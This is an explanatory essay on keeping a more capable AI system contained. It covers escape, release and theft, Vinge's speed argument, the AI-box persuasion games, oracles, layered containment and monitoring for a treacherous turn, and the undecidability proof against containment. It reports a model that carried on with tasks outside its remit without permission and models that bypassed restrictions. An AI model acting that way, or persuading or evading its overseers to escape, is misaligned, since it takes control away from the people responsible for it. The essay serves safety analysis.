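# Containing an AI system more capable than its operators, and why pressure to release it leads to many such systems

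## What containment and release mean

AI containment, which many writers call boxing, means limiting what an AI system can affect or communicate with outside its own computing environment. When most people first hear that a very capable AI might be dangerous, they ask why its operators can't just keep it locked up, since nobody has to connect it to the internet, sell it, or put it in charge of anything.

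The case against relying on that answer has three steps. First, a system more capable than its operators may be hard to contain. Second, even if they can contain it, money, power and rivalry tempt them or their competitors to release such systems. Third, once one capable system exists, copies, imitations and successors tend to follow before long.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A company might have containment that no AI could escape, and still release its system because a customer offered enough money. A system might escape from a laboratory whose owners never meant to sell it. Rivals might use published research to build ten similar systems while the original stayed contained.

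An AI system can get out because its containment fails or because its owners release it, so anyone who argues that it will stay contained has to address both. Let *p* be the chance that containment fails, and *q* the chance that the owners release the system when containment would have held. The chance that the system gets out is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. If *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.5, that chance is about 0.53, and perfect containment would only lower it to 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the formula applies generally. Better engineering lowers *p* but not *q*, and each additional holder of such a system has its own *p* and *q*.

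### Boxes, channels and gatekeepers

Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes boxing as an attempt to isolate a powerful AI from the world, except for limited communication with a human liaison. Most of the difficulty comes from that exception. A system that communicates with nobody is safe in the way a switched-off system is, but it is also about as useless. So any box worth building has at least one channel, meaning a path by which information or action passes between the system and the world. A network connection is a channel, and so are a robot arm and a line of text on a screen that somebody reads.

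A gatekeeper is a person with the authority to let the system out or to act on its output. Acting on the output matters because it can carry the system's influence outside the box, as when an engineer installs a program that the system wrote. Even an oracle AI, a system allowed to affect the world only by answering questions, has this channel, since people ask questions in order to do something with the answers. Bloom and Multicore accordingly set two challenges for the builders of any box, who must stop the system from reaching the world directly and from talking a person into letting it out.

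K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, proposed containing assemblers, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom, in sealed laboratories. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, a researcher could build anything inside, even something designed to be dangerous, and get nothing out "except for information". That is a strong guarantee for a dangerous object but a much weaker one for an AI, because an AI produces information.

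Containment limits what a system can reach, while alignment concerns what it aims at. A contained system might have terrible aims but no means of acting on them. An aligned system might have free access to the internet and still do only what its operators, the people or organisations that run it and decide what it may do, would want. Containment is attractive because it is meant to provide safety even when people do not know what their system aims at. The literature blurs this distinction, though. Bloom and Multicore list physical isolation, restricted inputs and outputs, periodic wiping of the system's memory, and a simulated world in which bad intentions would show up first, all of which limit reach. They also list "motivational control", which is alignment.

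Secrecy is also a separate matter, because it concerns who knows how to build the system. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) names sealed laboratories and secrecy about the details of development as distinct tactics, and a laboratory can use one without the other. It might seal its system perfectly but publish the design, which would let others build an unsealed one, or it might keep the design secret but connect the system to the outside world.

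### "More capable than its operators"

A system can be more capable than its operators in some domains and less capable in others, and by varying degrees, so no single threshold separates the two cases. It may find software flaws faster than anyone on the staff and prove theorems that none of them can follow, yet still show poor judgement about which task is worth doing or when to stop. Some skills matter more for containment than others. Skill at breaking into computers could help the system escape, and skill at persuasion could help it convince the gatekeeper to release it. Skill at mathematics has a less obvious effect. A gatekeeper who cannot follow the system's reasoning cannot check it, and must either trust the output or discard it.

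One way an AI system can be more capable than its operators is by thinking faster. *Engines of Creation* estimates that electronic hardware patterned on a brain could run about a million times faster than a biological brain. In ten seconds, such a machine could do roughly 2,800 hours of thinking, or about a year of eight-hour working days. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity" and thought a difference in quality would matter more. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might go a thousand years without a single human insight.

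Operators' capability also varies. A team with good tools, including other AI systems, can oversee work that no member could oversee alone. So the useful comparison is between the system and all its operators working together with their tools, in the domains relevant to the channels they have left open.

### Escape, release and theft

An escape happens when a system gets outside its limits against its operators' wishes. A voluntary release is a decision by people to give a system more users, more access or more freedom to act. A release can happen without new customers. For example, a company releases a model to a small degree when it lets the model run programs and browse the web internally, where before it only answered questions.

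Persuasion blurs the line between escape and release. If a system persuades a guard to break the operator's rules and let it out, that is an escape. If it misleads the operator's management about its safety and they approve a launch, that counts as a release, because the people in charge made the decision, even though they had bad information. The outside world might not notice the difference, but it matters when choosing a remedy, because stronger barriers don't prevent management from being misled into approving a launch.

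Theft of a model's weights fits neither definition. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A thief who copies them gets the system without the system acting or its owner agreeing. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its weights.

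### Degrees of access

Several arrangements fall between keeping an AI system on a sealed machine and releasing it as a file that anyone can download. The more open the arrangement, the less the operator can take back.

In an isolated test, a few staff run the model on machines with no outside connection. The operator can stop the run, wipe the machines and delete the weights, leaving only what the testers learned. In internal use, the company's own staff use the model for their work, but the company doesn't offer it to outsiders. The company can still switch the model off everywhere at once. By then, however, code the model wrote may be running in the company's products, and its advice may have shaped the design of the next model, and nobody can fully remove those effects.

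Access for selected partners became common in 2026. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that in June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, and gave the authorities the partners' details. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) described the same pattern that autumn. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon first to chosen cybersecurity workers, with paying customers to follow after more safety tests, and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations. Partners normally send their requests over a network while the weights stay with the developer, who can close an account at any time but cannot recall answers already supplied.

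Paid public access works the same way with far more users, and an episode in June 2026 tested how far a developer can reverse it. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported that Anthropic shut off all access, saying that it could not reliably block foreign nationals alone. Xataka reported that the suspension lasted almost three weeks. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model from everyone abruptly, but doing so is expensive and, as in this case, can cut off users the order did not cover.

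Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, it cannot take back the outputs users have received. A competitor can train another model on those outputs, a practice called distillation. Xataka reported that OpenAI had broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI attributed in part to people linked to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer.

The number of users doesn't fully measure access, because two customers can use the same weights and have quite different capabilities available to them. TechCentral noted that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic designed Fable for the general public and lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos.

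The widest form of release is to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Everyone who downloads the file has a complete working system that runs without the developer's servers. The developer can no longer shut the system off, as it could under any narrower form of access. It can take down the page, change the licence or decline to publish the next version, but none of these steps affects existing copies. A recall would require every holder to delete the file, including holders the developer has never heard of, and no one could verify that they had done so. Holders can also retrain the model, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The largest models need costly hardware, so far fewer people can run them well than can download them, but hardware gets cheaper and existing copies remain usable.

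### Where models stand in December 2026

The strongest models can now use software tools and carry out long tasks by themselves, as well as answer questions. In June, the US government was already worried about their skill at finding weaknesses in software. They are less good at staying within limits. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference in the autumn. Xataka reported that the model had failed alignment tests and had continued with tasks outside its remit without the user's permission, using outside tools and services as it did so. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a fast-widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Fear among staff is weak evidence about any particular model, but it does show that whether to release is an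 open question inside the companies.

### Good, Drexler and Vinge

In a paper that most writers date to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote the passage often leave off this condition. The condition is somewhat circular, because Good expected the method of control to come from the machine, which would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so. Good nevertheless opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In *The Social Implications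 of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already proposed that there should sooner or later be only one such "oracle", under the United Nations, in case several came into conflict.

According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human position, but held that people could surround them with rules or physical confinement, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution". *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) keeps to this general position, arguing that people can get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems they do not trust by setting several different ones to check each other. Drexler also accepted that rivalry would lead people to keep building such systems. *Engines of Creation* warns that stopping AI research in one country would at most let others take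 the lead.

Vinge agreed about the rivalry but rejected the rest. He wrote that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" because a confined system that thinks fast enough will eventually give its operators helpful advice that also sets it free.

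## Can less capable people hold a more capable system?

Vinge defended this conclusion with a thought experiment. Suppose your jailers have locked you in your house with only a limited data connection to the outside, and they think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that you would find a way out within some years of your own time. One hour for the jailers would give you about 114 years. Vinge expected such a fast mind to burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but even three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years to think.

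For the argument to work, the prisoner must also have some goal that leaving would serve, and there must be a way out that it can find by thinking about what it already knows. A million-fold speed advantage doesn't establish either condition.

### Time without information

Extra speed gives the prisoner more time to think but no new information. If a jailer takes one minute to answer a question, the prisoner experiences a wait of almost two years. If the jailers pass in one page of text a day, the prisoner gets one page every 2,700 years. Thought alone is enough for some problems, such as proving a theorem, but it can't tell the prisoner which of several possible locks is on the far side of the door. The prisoner could plan for each lock, but it would then have to try something at the jailers' pace, and they may see it and respond. So a fast mind can prepare each attempt extremely well but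 may not get many attempts.

Operators can also control how fast the system runs. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that people can slow down a simulated world while they decide what to do about the systems inside it. If a system would otherwise do 2,700 years of thinking a day, running it at a thousandth of the speed cuts that to 2.7 years. But speed is one of the main things anyone would want from such a system.

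Vinge's own example of the fast dog counts against relying on speed alone, since a fast human-level mind may never solve a problem that is beyond human ability. Escaping from a box may be within human ability, though, because people design boxes and make mistakes that other people can find. A mind with what Vinge called strong superhumanity, which thinks better as well as faster, would learn more from the same page of text, so a shortage of information would hamper it less. Nobody can say how much less, and Vinge found it hard to say even what strong superhumanity would be like.

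Today's models don't think a million times faster than people, but their operators can get part of the same effect by running many copies at once. Ten thousand copies that each work at a human pace do about 27 years of work in a day. That is a hundredth of Vinge's figure, and for some problems, work split among 10,000 copies accomplishes less than one long train of thought.

### Talking to the gatekeeper

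The argument from persuasion holds that a capable enough system can persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. A system that can communicate with its operators can get information and help from them. Somebody has to read what a useful system produces, what they read can influence them, and a more capable system can influence them more. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because influence might grow with capability and still level off well short of control, just as a more talented salesman sells more cars but some people still won't buy one.

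The earlier steps have decent evidence behind them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date. The model gave them evidence tailored to what they believed, and their belief fell by about 20%. According to influential theories, such beliefs should have resisted evidence because they meet psychological needs. By 2025, another experiment had found language models more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade.

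Still, a fall of 20% leaves most of the belief in place. The model also argued from evidence, and the people it argued with had no duty to resist it. A gatekeeper can also change their opinion without breaking a rule.

### The AI-box games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, devised a game to test the claim that a gatekeeper can always refuse to release an AI. Two people talk by text for at least two hours, one playing an AI in a box and the other its gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, with ten dollars at stake that March and twenty that July, and both gatekeepers let him out.

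He wrote the full rules after the second game. The AI player can promise anything within the story but can't offer the other person real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or by getting them to accept a dangerous design, even one a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may ignore logic, refuse to be convinced or drop out of character. Consulting friends or a committee is against the rules. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply claim to hand one over, and both then treat the cure as real. The AI player also supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

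Yudkowsky later played three more games for much larger stakes, won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped playing. Bloom and Multicore also record 26 games in which Justin Corwin played the AI with no time limit. They report that he got out in many of them but not all, and give no count. They list one published log, from a game between two other people, but most players have kept their logs private. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game, which the gatekeeper lost despite only having to go two hours without typing an agreed phrase.

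Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are very little evidence. Even with randomly chosen gatekeepers, that score would fit any underlying success rate from about 15% to about 95%. But his gatekeepers came to him, and his policy in 2002 was to play only people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine an AI persuading them. The players in his last three games seemed to him more curious than convinced. Corwin approached his own subjects, which avoids one kind of selection but may introduce another.

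The secrecy is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky kept the winning arguments secret because he thought anyone who read one would say that it wouldn't have worked on them. That is a fair point about how people react to a transcript, but without the transcripts, nobody can check whether the arguments would have worked on trained staff with something real at stake. Outsiders can't even rule out that a gatekeeper agreed to pretend, perhaps to make others take the danger seriously. Hal Finney, who had read the rules, suggested partly addressing this by letting third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve had been.

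Some features of the games understate the danger. The AI player is an ordinary human who has only an evening and can't offer anything of real value, whereas a working AI could offer real cures or money. If a person can sometimes win under those conditions, a much better persuader should win more often. The games count against the claim that no words could move a person who has firmly decided in advance, but we can't use them to estimate how often a well-run organisation would give in. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

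A real operator can also set up the decision in ways that the rules forbid. Yudkowsky suggested testing some of these, such as a committee whose members must all agree, or a gatekeeper who is physically able to release the system but has no right to. More recent defenders of containment add that operators can screen and train the staff who read the output, rotate them so that nobody spends long with the system, prevent them from changing its limits, and require answers in a dry, fixed format. These measures make it much harder for the system to talk one person into releasing it, but they do less to stop the organisation from following harmful advice that looks good to everybody. To address this, Drexler proposed in 2025 that several different AI systems check one another's answers.

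### A box that lets nothing out

If talking to the system is dangerous, its builders might avoid talking to it. Chalmers considered this in 2010 and called it the "leakproof singularity". People would create advanced AI inside a simulated world whose laws of physics let nothing escape, and study it from outside before deciding whether to give it access to the real world.

Chalmers concluded that truly leakproof containment is impossible, or at least pointless. To get any use from the system, people must at least observe it, which lets information out. That information can change what the observers do, and they control the remaining barriers. So a system that knows enough about people could behave in whatever way would lead its observers to let it out, even if it never exchanged a word with them. Many of the benefits people hope for also depend on giving the system more access.

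The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. The second half depends on how much information comes out and what people do with it, and operators have more control over both than Chalmers's conclusion suggests. Suppose a system may give only one yes-or-no answer, and its operators decide beforehand what they will do in either case. If both courses of action are acceptable, the answer cannot lead to a third. In general, an answer of *k* binary digits can select among at most 2^*k* courses of action. Ten digits allow 1,024, which a committee could review, but a page of prose allows far more than anyone could check in advance. The guarantee also weakens as answers accumulate, because a thousand yes-or-no answers carry as much information as one answer a thousand binary digits long.

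Chalmers saw that the information entering the system also matters. A system with access to human writing could model human psychology, so the builders of a leakproof world would have to withhold such texts, avoid all conversation with the system, and remove any quirks of design from which it might learn about its makers. Developers of today's language models fail to meet this condition from the start, because they train the models on enormous quantities of human writing. Someone could still try to build a capable system without human writing, but it would be very different from the systems that companies now sell.

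Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wants to get out almost certainly will. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier systems that are nearer to human ability. People could expect at least an initial period in which to observe them safely, and could then relax the barriers in stages if they liked what they saw. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a confinement protocol with a similarly modest purpose, to delay possible harm while people benefit from the system. He would have kept the system confined permanently, even with reason to think it benign. Chalmers was unsure about that, because somebody will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and it would be better for the first one to be benign.

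### Oracles

An oracle AI is a compromise between a leakproof box and an open one. Its operators leave one channel open for answers and close the rest. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that operators should always put physical limits on such a system, but that these limits are not enough to make it safe. They also examined ways to shape the system's goals and found none that was reliable yet. Even so, they judged making an oracle safe to be simpler than making an unrestricted AI safe.

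An AI system with a screen for its answers, a robot arm and a bank account can do any harm that it could do with the screen alone, so removing the arm and the account can only reduce the danger. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accordingly calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" and adds that operators can take further precautions. The comparison assumes that people would use the two systems in the same way, but an operator who thinks an oracle is harmless may consult it on matters that nobody would hand over to an unrestricted system.

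The same work lists traps, social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) and dependence on the oracle among the remaining dangers. Dependence is perhaps the hardest to guard against, because it can develop without any deception. Suppose a company has followed an oracle's excellent advice for five years. Its staff may no longer be able to do the work without it, and although they still have the right to reject an answer, they have lost most of their ability to tell when they should.

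### Why the box might hold anyway

A more capable system can't necessarily win every contest, though the two ideas are sometimes conflated in these arguments. A chess master who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player. If someone encrypts a message with a secret, truly random key as long as the message, and uses that key only once, a reader without the key learns nothing except the message's length, however clever the reader is. No law of nature requires software to contain flaws. Intruders who break into a program without a stolen password typically exploit a missing check, which careful programmers can include. It is possible to verify one small, simple barrier even though computer scientists have proved that no general method can decide for every program whether it is safe to run.

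How much this helps depends on how much access the operators give the system. They decide what it can reach, and they have a large advantage when it can reach little. Each additional tool, user or connection gives them more to defend, and the system needs only one gap that they failed to close.

Defenders of containment also rely on several layers of protection. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models a containment system on a nuclear power plant. When detectors in a reactor register a rise in neutrons, control rods drop in. If the rods fail, water follows, and a concrete shell and an exclusion zone are there for the worst case. Turchin's system has four levels. The first is designing the AI to fail safely. The second is limiting its abilities and watching for signs that it is turning against its owners. The third isolates it from the outside world, and the fourth is meant to stop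 it if it gets out. Turchin lists more than 50 measures across these levels, many of them fragile on their own.

If the layers fail independently, four layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 10,000. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the system persuades someone with the necessary authority to switch off all four. The total risk is then slightly over 1%, and a fifth layer would make almost no difference. Layered containment therefore also needs safeguards to ensure that no single person or fault can disable every layer. The reactor comparison is weak here too, because an AI system, unlike neutrons, can search for gaps in its containment. Turchin thinks layered containment has a fairly good chance of holding a human-level AI but would probably fail against a superintelligence, so its main purpose is to stop the contained system from improving itself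 into one.

Much of the plan depends on catching what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the moment when an AI begins to work against its owners. An AI cannot hide its intentions before it has decided to hide them, so for a short time anyone who can read its reasoning could see the turn coming. Turchin concedes that this period might last only a millisecond, and that people could not read the internal workings of most neural networks. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor reading it might notice the turn, provided that the written reasoning reflects the process that produces the answer.

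A system trained to answer questions may have no aim that leaving would serve, unlike Vinge's prisoner, who wants to get out. Chalmers's verdict on superintelligence applies only if the system wants to get out. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) gives the standard answer to this objection, which is that some natural goals would lead a system to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or talk its developers into something dangerous, even though nobody built it to do so. A system can pursue most goals better with more resources, and can't pursue them at all once it is switched off. If that is right, the tests developers would hope to use to learn such a system's goals may themselves be unsafe.

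That answer applies only to some goals, and it doesn't establish how common those goals would be. The chance of an escape is the chance that the system tries to escape multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If only one system in ten would try, the risk is a tenth of what it would be if all of them did. An operator can reasonably take comfort from that, but still needs containment in case the comfort is misplaced.

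A system can also do harm or cross a limit without turning against anyone. Turchin mentions an AI that is told to remove all spherical objects from a room and cuts off the head of a person standing there. It has no hidden plan for a monitor to catch, because it is following its instructions as it interprets them. Real models have likewise bypassed restrictions while finishing an assigned task.

### Using it rarely

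Imperfect containment can be enough if operators rarely use the system. Suppose that each use carries an independent chance *ε* of catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* uses safely is then (1 − *ε*)^*n*. In Turchin's example, *ε* is one in 10,000 and the system is used 1,000 times, which gives about a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong. At the same risk per use, that chance falls to 37% after 10,000 uses and to less than one in 20,000 after 100,000.

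Turchin thinks a small number of uses might be enough, because people would need the most capable systems only for a few extremely hard problems, such as ageing or interstellar travel. He contrasts this with a self-driving car, which has to avoid a fatal error in every second of a million hours on the road, or 3.6 billion seconds. He also suggests that instead of asking an oracle about one drug after another, its operators could ask it once for a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, then run that program as often as they liked. But the oracle would have produced the program, so somebody would still have to check it or trust it.

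The formula assumes that every use is equally risky, but Turchin doesn't believe this. He supposes that people could run an oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times without endangering the world, but that an oracle with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. He admits that this scale is rough and breaks down at high levels. If he is right, rationing uses helps with systems near human level but not with those far above it. The formula also assumes that uses are independent, which they may not be. A system that remembers earlier conversations can build on them, so operators would have to wipe its memory between questions for the formula to hold.

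Even a small risk per use, *ε*, adds up at the scale people use AI now. For a 90% chance of no failure in a billion uses, *ε* would have to be about one in ten billion, and a popular public service can pass a billion requests quickly. Turchin has since said that most of the ideas in his containment model are unlikely to work now, with many simultaneous chats and open-weight models.

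## The proof that containment cannot be computed, and what it leaves open

The arguments from speed and persuasion suggest that a more capable system might well get out, but they don't prove that it must. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offered a proof, arguing from the mathematics of computation that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The journal version (2021) drew wide press coverage. The central proof is correct, but it concerns something narrower than what most people mean by containment.

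### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will never stop, because the theorem is true, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Running a program doesn't always show whether it will finish, since one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer for each possible input. Two examples are "Is this number even?" and "Does this program halt on this input?" The second is known as the halting problem. A decision problem is decidable if a single algorithm finishes with the right answer for every input, and undecidable otherwise.

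Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program, *Halt*, could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Somebody could then write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses *Halt* to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program runs forever if *Halt* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *Halt* predicts that it will run forever. *Halt* is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

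Turing reasoned about an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any other Turing machine's program from a description of that machine. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers are universal machines.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that *R* on *D* will harm people, and "allows it otherwise". By this definition, a computer sealed in concrete is not contained, because the concrete also blocks harmless actions.

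A strategy of this kind has to tell harmful runs from harmless ones. So suppose there is a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always decides correctly whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and build a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something that harms people. Running *T* is harmless in itself, because *T* only calculates and has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly if *T* halts:

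Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is true ⇔ *T* halts on *I*.

Anyone with Harm could use it to find out whether any given program halts on a given input. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so Harm can't exist.

This shows that no procedure works for all programs, but a superintelligence is only one program. To close the gap, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be complex enough to simulate a universal machine, that its input can include anything such a machine can run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Anyone checking it would then have to account for every possible *T* and *I*.

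Alfonseca and colleagues also use a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, where a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no general procedure can decide which programs are superintelligent. That doesn't follow. Anyone can tell that a particular program plays good chess by watching it win a thousand games, even though no procedure can decide this for every possible program.

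Rice's theorem also applies only to what a program does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that properties of a program's description, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states, are decidable.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but somebody might still prove that a particular program is safe. This was the main point of criticism from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

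CSER also objected to the added assumption. A person with pencil and paper could in principle work through any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and we don't call them unpredictable in principle. Designers could likewise build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER accepted that such a system might still be very hard to predict in practice. Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but even he grants that people can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe.

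Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of the problem by comparing it to finding busy beavers. Among the simple Turing machines with *n* states that eventually halt, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on its tape. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that about 40 others never halt. They thought it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligence for harm would be harder still. But in 2024 an online collaboration determined whether each five-state machine halts, using a computer-checked proof. No single method can determine this for every *n*, though each particular *n* has an answer that people might find. Busy beavers are also the most extreme programs of their size, whereas engineers can choose to write programs that are easy to analyse.

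*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues from the theorem that, since nobody can check an arbitrary finished model, designers should build the guarantees into a model's architecture, including a guarantee that it always halts. Halting is easy to guarantee for today's language models because operators can cap the length of an answer, but a model that always halts can still give terrible advice.

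Real machines also have limited memory, while the proof assumes an unlimited tape. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^*n* states. If it is still running after 2^*n* steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so the halting problem is decidable for that computer. This helps very little in practice, because even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

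Gumbau Mezquita similarly shows that exhaustive search can decide whether any fixed, finite system is safe, but that the search is impractically long in the worst case. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast checker can clear every safe system without also clearing some unsafe ones. For systems that rewrite themselves, no general algorithm can tell whether a safety property will survive the next change. This result also concerns arbitrary systems. An operator can forbid changes, or allow only those that come with a proof, but either rule would exclude some useful changes.

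### A cautious checker

A checker can avoid clearing harmful programs if it is allowed to refuse harmless ones. Suppose engineers submit 1,000 programs, of which 990 are harmless and 10 are harmful. The checker runs each one in a sealed simulation for up to a million steps. It clears a program that finishes in that time without attempting anything harmful, and refuses all the others. If 700 of the harmless programs finish in time, the checker clears those 700 and refuses all 10 harmful programs along with 290 harmless ones, about 29% of the harmless total.

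The time limit also resolves an objection that Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, raised in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. He said that operators could not tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it, which would make the algorithm unusable. With a time limit, operators can treat no verdict by the deadline as a refusal.

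A second check can reduce the number of harmless programs refused. If the programs can't write new instructions while they run, the checker can read each program's text and clear any program with no instruction capable of harm, even one that would run forever. If this clears 250 of the 290, only 40 harmless programs are still refused, or about 4%. These numbers are invented, but real checkers combine methods in the same way.

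Even with unlimited time, no combination of methods can eventually clear every harmless program without ever clearing a harmful one. Suppose a checker could do this. We could give it HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and then causes harm, and run *T* on *I* ourselves at the same time. If *T* halts, we will see it halt. If *T* never halts, HaltHarm is harmless, so the checker will eventually clear it. One of these must happen, so we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

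How much the refusals matter depends on which programs are refused. New and complicated programs tend to be the hardest to check, and they may be the ones people most want a very capable system to write.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues add that approximate methods might decide whether a machine is harmful with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. They therefore call "total containment" impossible, whereas the 2016 preprint made the claim about containment in general. Even a low average error rate may offer little protection, though, if a capable system can search for the rare program that the checker gets wrong. A cautious checker is safer in this respect because its only mistakes are refusals of safe programs, provided that its simulation matches the real world.

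### Barriers that do not predict

An operator can also stop a harmful action without predicting it. The operator can run HaltHarm without knowing whether *T* halts, and block the harmful action if the program attempts it, which it will do only if *T* halts. Ordinary processors work this way when they stop a program from writing to memory reserved for another. They apply the same rule to every program without analysing any of them first. A missing network cable is a simpler barrier of the same kind.

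A barrier like this has to recognise the action it blocks. An attempt to write to a forbidden memory address is easy to recognise, but a harmful sentence is much harder, because the same financial advice can help one reader and ruin another. The proof avoids this difficulty by treating harm as an explicit operation in the program. Harm from people acting on an AI's advice would be difficult to predict even if the halting problem were decidable.

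### Proving things about real software

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that people can verify particular programs. They acknowledged that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property, works in areas such as train scheduling. But they argued that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input, which they thought unavoidable if people want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

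Verification has since become practical for much more software. It used to take years of expert work; the proof of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in a few weeks (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

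The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into mathematical statements about the compiled programs. Claude then wrote proofs that the programs would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

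Claude also found hundreds of hidden bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. One of them appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. The theorem also leaves this option open, since engineers who can't prove a program safe can change it until a proof succeeds. Claude still could not prove some statements, and Anthropic published them.

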